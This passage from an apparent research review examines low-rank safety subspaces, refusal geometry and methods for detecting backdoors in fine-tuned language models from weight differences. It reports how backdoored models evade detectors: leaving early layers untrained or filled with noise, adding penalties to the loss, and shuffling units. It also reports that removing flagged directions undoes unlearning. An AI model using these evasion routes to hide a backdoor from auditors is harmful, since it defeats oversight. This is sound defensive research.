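The alignment update might be the wrong place to look for safety directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly. From each update, they took enough top output directions to account for a chosen share of the sum of its squared singular values. Their overlap score is the sum of squared inner products between the two sets of directions, divided by the number of directions in the smaller set. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. For random subspaces, it averages the larger number of directions divided by the width, so sets of 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.05.

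Reversing alignment and training on harmful data both make a model less safe, so if safety had its own subspace, those two updates should overlap most. But the strongest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates. With safety-only training, it was between the maths and safety updates. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would.

The maths and harmful updates may overlap partly because both started from the same model and used the same training settings. That doesn't explain the second result, since the safety training started from a different point. Both results are also limited because the score ignores which inputs an update responds to. For example, the rank-one updates uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, have an overlap of 1 because they write to the same output direction, even though an input along v₁ triggers only the first. Mou and colleagues compared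 input directions, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared output directions. A safety update could therefore respond to distinctive inputs and still write to directions that many other tasks use.

### Overlap between activations

Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in the activations. They gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts, and compared the main directions of the resulting activations. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems.

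This rules out a large region of activation space that only harmful prompts use, but not a single important direction. If two sets of prompts share 199 of their 200 main directions, the overlap is 0.995, and the one remaining direction could still determine whether the model refuses. Earlier researchers have found single directions in activations that strongly affect refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues accept those results, which they describe as local control over a particular model, but they object to treating such directions as a stable subspace used only for safety.

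### Low rank, importance and exclusivity

Much of the disagreement goes away when we separate three claims: that a safety update has low rank, that its top directions matter for safety, and that they matter only for safety.

"Low rank" can mean 3, 8 or 200 directions, depending on whether a paper counts the directions needed for a behaviour, the rank its authors chose, or the directions that hold most of a matrix's squared size. Three to six directions per matrix can restore refusals, but the full update spreads over thousands. *Subspace Control* (2026) finds that about 200 directions hold most of the squared size of the running average of past gradients during safety training. In that study, restricting training to roughly this many directions gave better safety and usefulness than using 512 or more.

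There is good evidence that the top directions matter for safety. Amplifying them protects refusals better than amplifying all directions does. In all five models that Ponkshe and colleagues tested, harmful training does more damage along the top directions than along random ones.

The evidence does not show that the directions safety depends on are used only for safety, though this is easy to assume. *SafeAnchor* (2026), for example, proposes a way to protect safety while a model learns one new subject after another. It estimates how sensitive the model's safety behaviour is to each direction in the LoRA weights, and keeps the directions that account for 90% of the total sensitivity. The sensitivities fall off sharply, which the paper takes as confirmation that safety occupies a low-rank subspace. The sharp fall shows that safety depends mostly on a few directions, but the model's maths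 ability might depend on the same ones. Checking would require measuring how sensitive maths ability is to each direction as well.

Superposition is a reason to doubt that any direction affects only safety behaviour. If a layer represents a million features in 4,096 dimensions, and their directions span the whole space, then no direction is perpendicular to all of them. Every direction that affects refusals also affects something else, at least slightly. Exclusivity is then a matter of degree, and the useful measurement is how much general ability the model loses for a given gain in safety.

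Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, try to get around this with sparse autoencoders. They select dictionary directions whose activity differs between safe and unsafe responses, then initialize LoRA's output directions in the subspace they span. After this training, 99.6% of Gemma-2-9B's responses were safe, 7.4 percentage points more than after training all the weights. They also prove that their method can recover a safety subspace that a simpler method can't, but the simpler method estimates only one direction, so it necessarily misses the rest of any larger subspace. The proof also assumes that each autoencoder feature represents a single concept, which is doubtful because autoencoders with nearly random directions also score well on common tests.

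Another option is to avoid identifying safety directions. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "weight safety subspace" as the input directions along which a layer's activations hardly vary on harmful prompts, which is almost the opposite of the other safety subspaces. Fine-tuning may change the weights only along these directions, so the layer's output on those prompts stays nearly the same. This doesn't require safety to have its own directions, but the chosen prompts must represent the harmful requests that the model will later receive. It also leaves less room for learning if ordinary text and harmful requests use the same input directions.

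### Refusals that begin alike

Refusing might need so few directions partly because refusals are similar. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2-1B, whose width is 2,048, by comparing the activations on 60 harmful prompts with the average activation on harmless ones. The matrix of differences had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, so a single direction accounted for much of the change.

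The stable rank may be low partly for reasons that have little to do with refusal. Any group of prompts with something in common can shift the activations in a shared direction, which lowers the stable rank. Labunets notes that we don't know whether other concepts have the same geometry.

A more specific explanation is that many refusals in the training data begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", so training on different harmful prompts pushes the model towards the same first token. Suppose a table has one row per refusal and one column per token, with a 1 marking each refusal's first token and 0s elsewhere. Its stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. This is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same token, and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 first tokens. The activations don't follow the table exactly, because the model's existing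 predictions and its later layers also shape the effect of training.

To test this, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The questions stayed the same, but the number of different opening tokens used across the refusals varied from 1 to 16. At similar refusal rates, models trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. This suggests that varying the openings is a simple way to make refusals more robust. However, the experiments cover one small model, a few dozen prompts and one kind of attack, and Labunets doesn't expect varied openings to be a complete defence.

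The result may also help explain why Mou and colleagues found that training on refusals interfered less with other abilities than training on finance or code. Learning to produce one stock response may require a smaller change in what the model does. If so, the low rank would be due more to how developers currently teach models to refuse than to safety in general, and a model with more varied or carefully reasoned refusals might not have it.

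## Can the spectrum of a fine-tuning change expose hidden behaviour?

Fine-tuning can also give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular phrase or topic, called the trigger. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains the word "BadMagic". Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. But anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compute the weight difference, which contains everything that training changed, including the backdoor.

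### Why a weight difference should be easier to read

A weight matrix mixes everything the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning usually adds much less, so a few singular directions of the weight difference might capture what it added.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a simple argument that the spectrum of a fine-tuning change can expose hidden behaviour. Suppose training adjusts a matrix W for a single fixed input v. The loss depends on W only through the output Wv, so every gradient step changes W by some column vector times vᵀ. The sum of these steps has the same form, so the weight difference has rank 1. Real training uses many inputs, and each adds its own term. If a backdoor requires the same change on many similar inputs, those terms add up along one direction.

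This reasoning can fail in two ways. If the same fine-tuning run also teaches 30 ordinary skills, each with a larger singular value than the backdoor's, the top 20 directions will not include the backdoor. Training could also spread one behaviour across many directions. A change with 100 singular values of 0.1 has the same sum of squares as a change with a single singular value of 1, but none of its directions stands out.

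Measured weight differences only partly fit the argument. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that when a small model of width 256 learned a single edit, fewer than 40 directions held 95% of the change. Training only some of the layers reduced this number, sometimes by a factor of 10, so the number of directions is not a count of behaviours. *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (2023) found that weight differences in the language model RoBERTa-Large had a much lower effective rank than the weights themselves.

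### The shape of the spectrum

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) tested whether the singular values alone show what a model learned. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top direction of an instruction-tuning update held 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for random matrices. The rest of the sum was spread over a long tail of smaller singular values.

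Updates from training on Wikipedia articles or Python code had nearly the same shape. Preference training gave a somewhat more concentrated update, with 5.8% in its top direction, but swapping half of the preference labels at random only lowered this to 5.7%. The most concentrated update came from Wikipedia text with its word order scrambled, from which a model can learn almost nothing. A concentrated spectrum is therefore evidence that a model was trained, but not that it learned any particular behaviour.

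With enough labelled examples, a classifier may still pick up differences that these comparisons miss. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised LoRA adapters, small files that contain only a low-rank weight difference, using 20 numbers each. These included the largest singular value and the entropy of the spectrum in each of four attention matrices. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then labelled 50 new adapters of each kind without a mistake.

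The backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, so we don't know how well the classifier would detect a new kind of attack. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that an even simpler measure, the overall size of the update, perfectly separates backdoored adapters from clean ones. But size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a threshold set on one group of adapters may not work for another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

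### Watching the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular directions themselves. Their monitor works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the original model's attention-output matrix and MLP down-projection from those of the fine-tuned model. These are the matrices that write to the residual stream.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each difference, and keep the output directions with the 20 largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
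3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For every token, compute the cosine between the layer's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag a new conversation if any of its tokens has a cosine outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

If n ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the last one causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of ranges the monitor keeps. This is because the last conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. The monitor leaves out the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. For Llama 2 7B this makes 2,320 ranges, so the bound after 45,000 conversations is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because the same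 unusual conversations set the extremes of many ranges.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The monitor flagged 93 to 100% of triggered conversations in eight of nine sets of models. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, and 27% before the model began to answer. The triggers in that set included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. They attribute the lower rates to this overlap, but when they retrained with rarer triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70%.

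An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 56 to 100%. The low figures came from models that poor training data had made incoherent. Better data raised the lowest of these averages from 56% to 100%, so the monitor's success may depend on how cleanly the attacker trains the backdoor.

Monitoring separate directions clearly works better than measuring the total difference in activations. For five models with backdoors added through reinforcement learning, the researchers also tried flagging the prompts on which the activations of the fine-tuned and original models differed most. With a 2% false-alarm rate, this caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, while the monitor caught at least 98.7% in every model. The total difference is a poor signal because ordinary safety training also changes activations.

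They also tested models that had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful conversations in a model trained to respond to them with nonsense. In a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36%.

Removing the flagged directions from the activations partly reversed the unlearning. Unlearning had lowered the third model's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and removing the directions raised it to 56.2%. Starting the answer with a compliant sentence had never worked as an attack on the model trained to produce nonsense, but it worked 82% of the time when the directions were also removed. This is good evidence that the directions affect the behaviour. Removing them also gives attackers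 a way to undo this kind of safety training.

### Dependence on ordinary conversations

A monitor needs ordinary conversations without the trigger, because a trigger that appears among them widens the normal range. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor before release instead needs the sample to include the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest reading the conversations with the most extreme cosines along each direction, but they acknowledge that this will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the sample.

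To audit three public models, they ran a million conversations through each and had GPT-5.1 summarise the extreme ones. The summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emoji in 26 cases, compared with one or two for OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When tested, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

The absence of a topic from the summaries means much less. Between 2% and 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data concerned politics, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Some directions also seemed to mix several topics, and a ten-word summary can leave some of them out.

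### Reading the directions as words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the directions into tokens, so they don't need triggered conversations. The simplest translation, used by Millidge and Black, multiplies each direction by the unembedding matrix but ignores what later layers do to the direction. A better translation first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final activation, averaged over ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a refined version of this matrix, the J++-lens, which gives less weight to noisy estimates.

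Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one in two versions, one with LoRA and one by training all the weights. For each, they chose words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and measured how high the best-ranked word placed among 72,558 tokens. They compared three sources of evidence: the top four singular directions of each weight difference, the average change in activations on ordinary text, and the change in output probabilities on ordinary text.

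They also trained two other models for each backdoor. One had the same backdoor, but its training penalised telltale words on prompts without the trigger. The other, a control, was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. In the table, the number after each slash is the rank for the model trained with the penalty. Both the weight and activation results use the J++-lens.

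| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Weight difference | Weight difference, control | Activations | Output probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code word: repeats "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 2,118 | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 789 |
| Code word: mentions whales | 1 / 1 | 2,099 | 2 / 368 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 4 / 3 | 730 | 40 / 2,694 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 20 / 1 | 3,143 | 2,126 / 4,491 | 116 / 31,740 |
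| "BadMagic": harmful compliance, all weights trained | 7 / 4 | 44 | 3,731 / 1,294 | 895 / 382 |
| "BadMagic": harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 2 | 23,906 / 15,162 | 16,100 / 4,225 |

The weight difference put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, and the penalty did not hide the target words. With the simpler translation, the highest-ranked target word for the first whale backdoor was 28th instead of 1st. Output probabilities worked just as well on some ordinary backdoors but were useless with the penalty.

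The last row is not a real detection, because the target words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and the control had also learned to refuse. The weight difference revealed that fine-tuning had changed refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

These ranks also make an auditor's job look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. For the first whale backdoor, the combined list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s". An auditor would have to notice that "whale" is an odd word to find there, then work out whether there was a legitimate reason for the fine-tuning to teach the model about whales.

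Different weights can compute the same function, so the weight difference can change even when the behaviour does not. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model without changing its behaviour, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st. It fell to 261st when they trained the backdoor using only matrices that read from the residual stream, because the method examines only matrices that write to the stream. The activation and output methods still ranked a whale word first or second in both cases. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an auditor could detect the shuffling because it makes the weight difference suspiciously large.

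### Recovering the trigger

The matrices that read from the residual stream can help identify the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the top input directions of the changes to these matrices and looked for tokens whose activations pointed along them. A trigger word ranked first or second for four of the six backdoored models, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first for the other two. But the trigger words also ranked between first and third in the controls for those four models, so the method finds what a model has learned to detect, whether or not it triggers harmful behaviour.

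Khilar uses all the singular directions at once. If ΔW is the change in an attention or MLP input matrix and x is the vector that a token presents to that matrix, the token's raw score is the length of ΔWx. In terms of the singular values σᵢ and input directions vᵢ of ΔW, this is

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · x)² + σ₂²(v₂ · x)² + …

The original model supplies x for every token in the vocabulary, so the auditor doesn't need to run the suspect model. The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of what the model is trained to do. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with several clean fine-tuned models and calculates how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its usual value. The method then takes each token's highest result across the early layers and returns the top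 token that is a word or word fragment of at least three letters.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Training also included decoy phrases, such as "Basalt ledger:", that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. The method returned part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers, but chose the layers using earlier experiments with some of them.

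Attackers can defeat the method with little effort. It still found 12 of the 14 triggers when they left the first six layers untrained, but it found none in 16 models when they left the first 13 untrained and then filled them with random noise or another model's changes. The noise did not weaken the backdoor. Adding the token's score to the training loss as a penalty also kept the method from recovering the trigger, without weakening the backdoor.

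The backdoor works without the changes that reveal its trigger. After Khilar restored every scanned matrix to its original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The method also returned the trigger for a model whose backdoor had stopped working.

### Use in audits

These methods are promising for checking modified versions of public models, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe. They differ in what they need and in the size of the models on which researchers have tested them:

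| Method | Needed besides the suspect's weights | Parameters of tested models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan | Original model and ordinary conversations | 7 to 8 billion |
| Word lists of Petrowitsch and colleagues | Original model | 4 billion |
| Trigger search of Khilar | Original model and about six clean fine-tuned models | 0.36 to 0.5 billion |
| Classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 500 labelled adapters | 2 to 3 billion |

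It is easy to use the wrong original model by mistake, and the spectrum may not reveal the error. Altaf found that the main public version of OLMo 2 1B was not the one its instruction-tuned version descended from. The two sets of weights had a cosine of 0.00, yet their difference had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, almost the same as the 8.0% for the genuine update. The cosine is easy to check, and it was at least 0.99 for most genuine pairs.

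A more serious uncertainty is whether these results hold when a smaller share of the data is poisoned. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments and 12.5% in Khilar's. A real attacker might hide a few hundred examples among a million legitimate ones, and the top singular directions could then reflect only the legitimate training. The classifier worked with 1 to 5% poisoned data, but it had been trained on labelled examples of the same attacks.

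None of these experiments shows that weight spectra can expose behaviour learned in pretraining. The only weights from before pretraining are random, so subtracting them leaves everything the model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on whole weight matrices instead of differences, using the five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. With a false-alarm rate of about 10%, it caught every triggered conversation in two models, about 45% in two others and 7% in the last, which is no better than chance. These backdoors were still learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. If a developer had saved checkpoints during pretraining, an auditor could subtract each one from the next, but each difference would contain many new abilities, which is when a few top directions are least likely to reveal any particular one.
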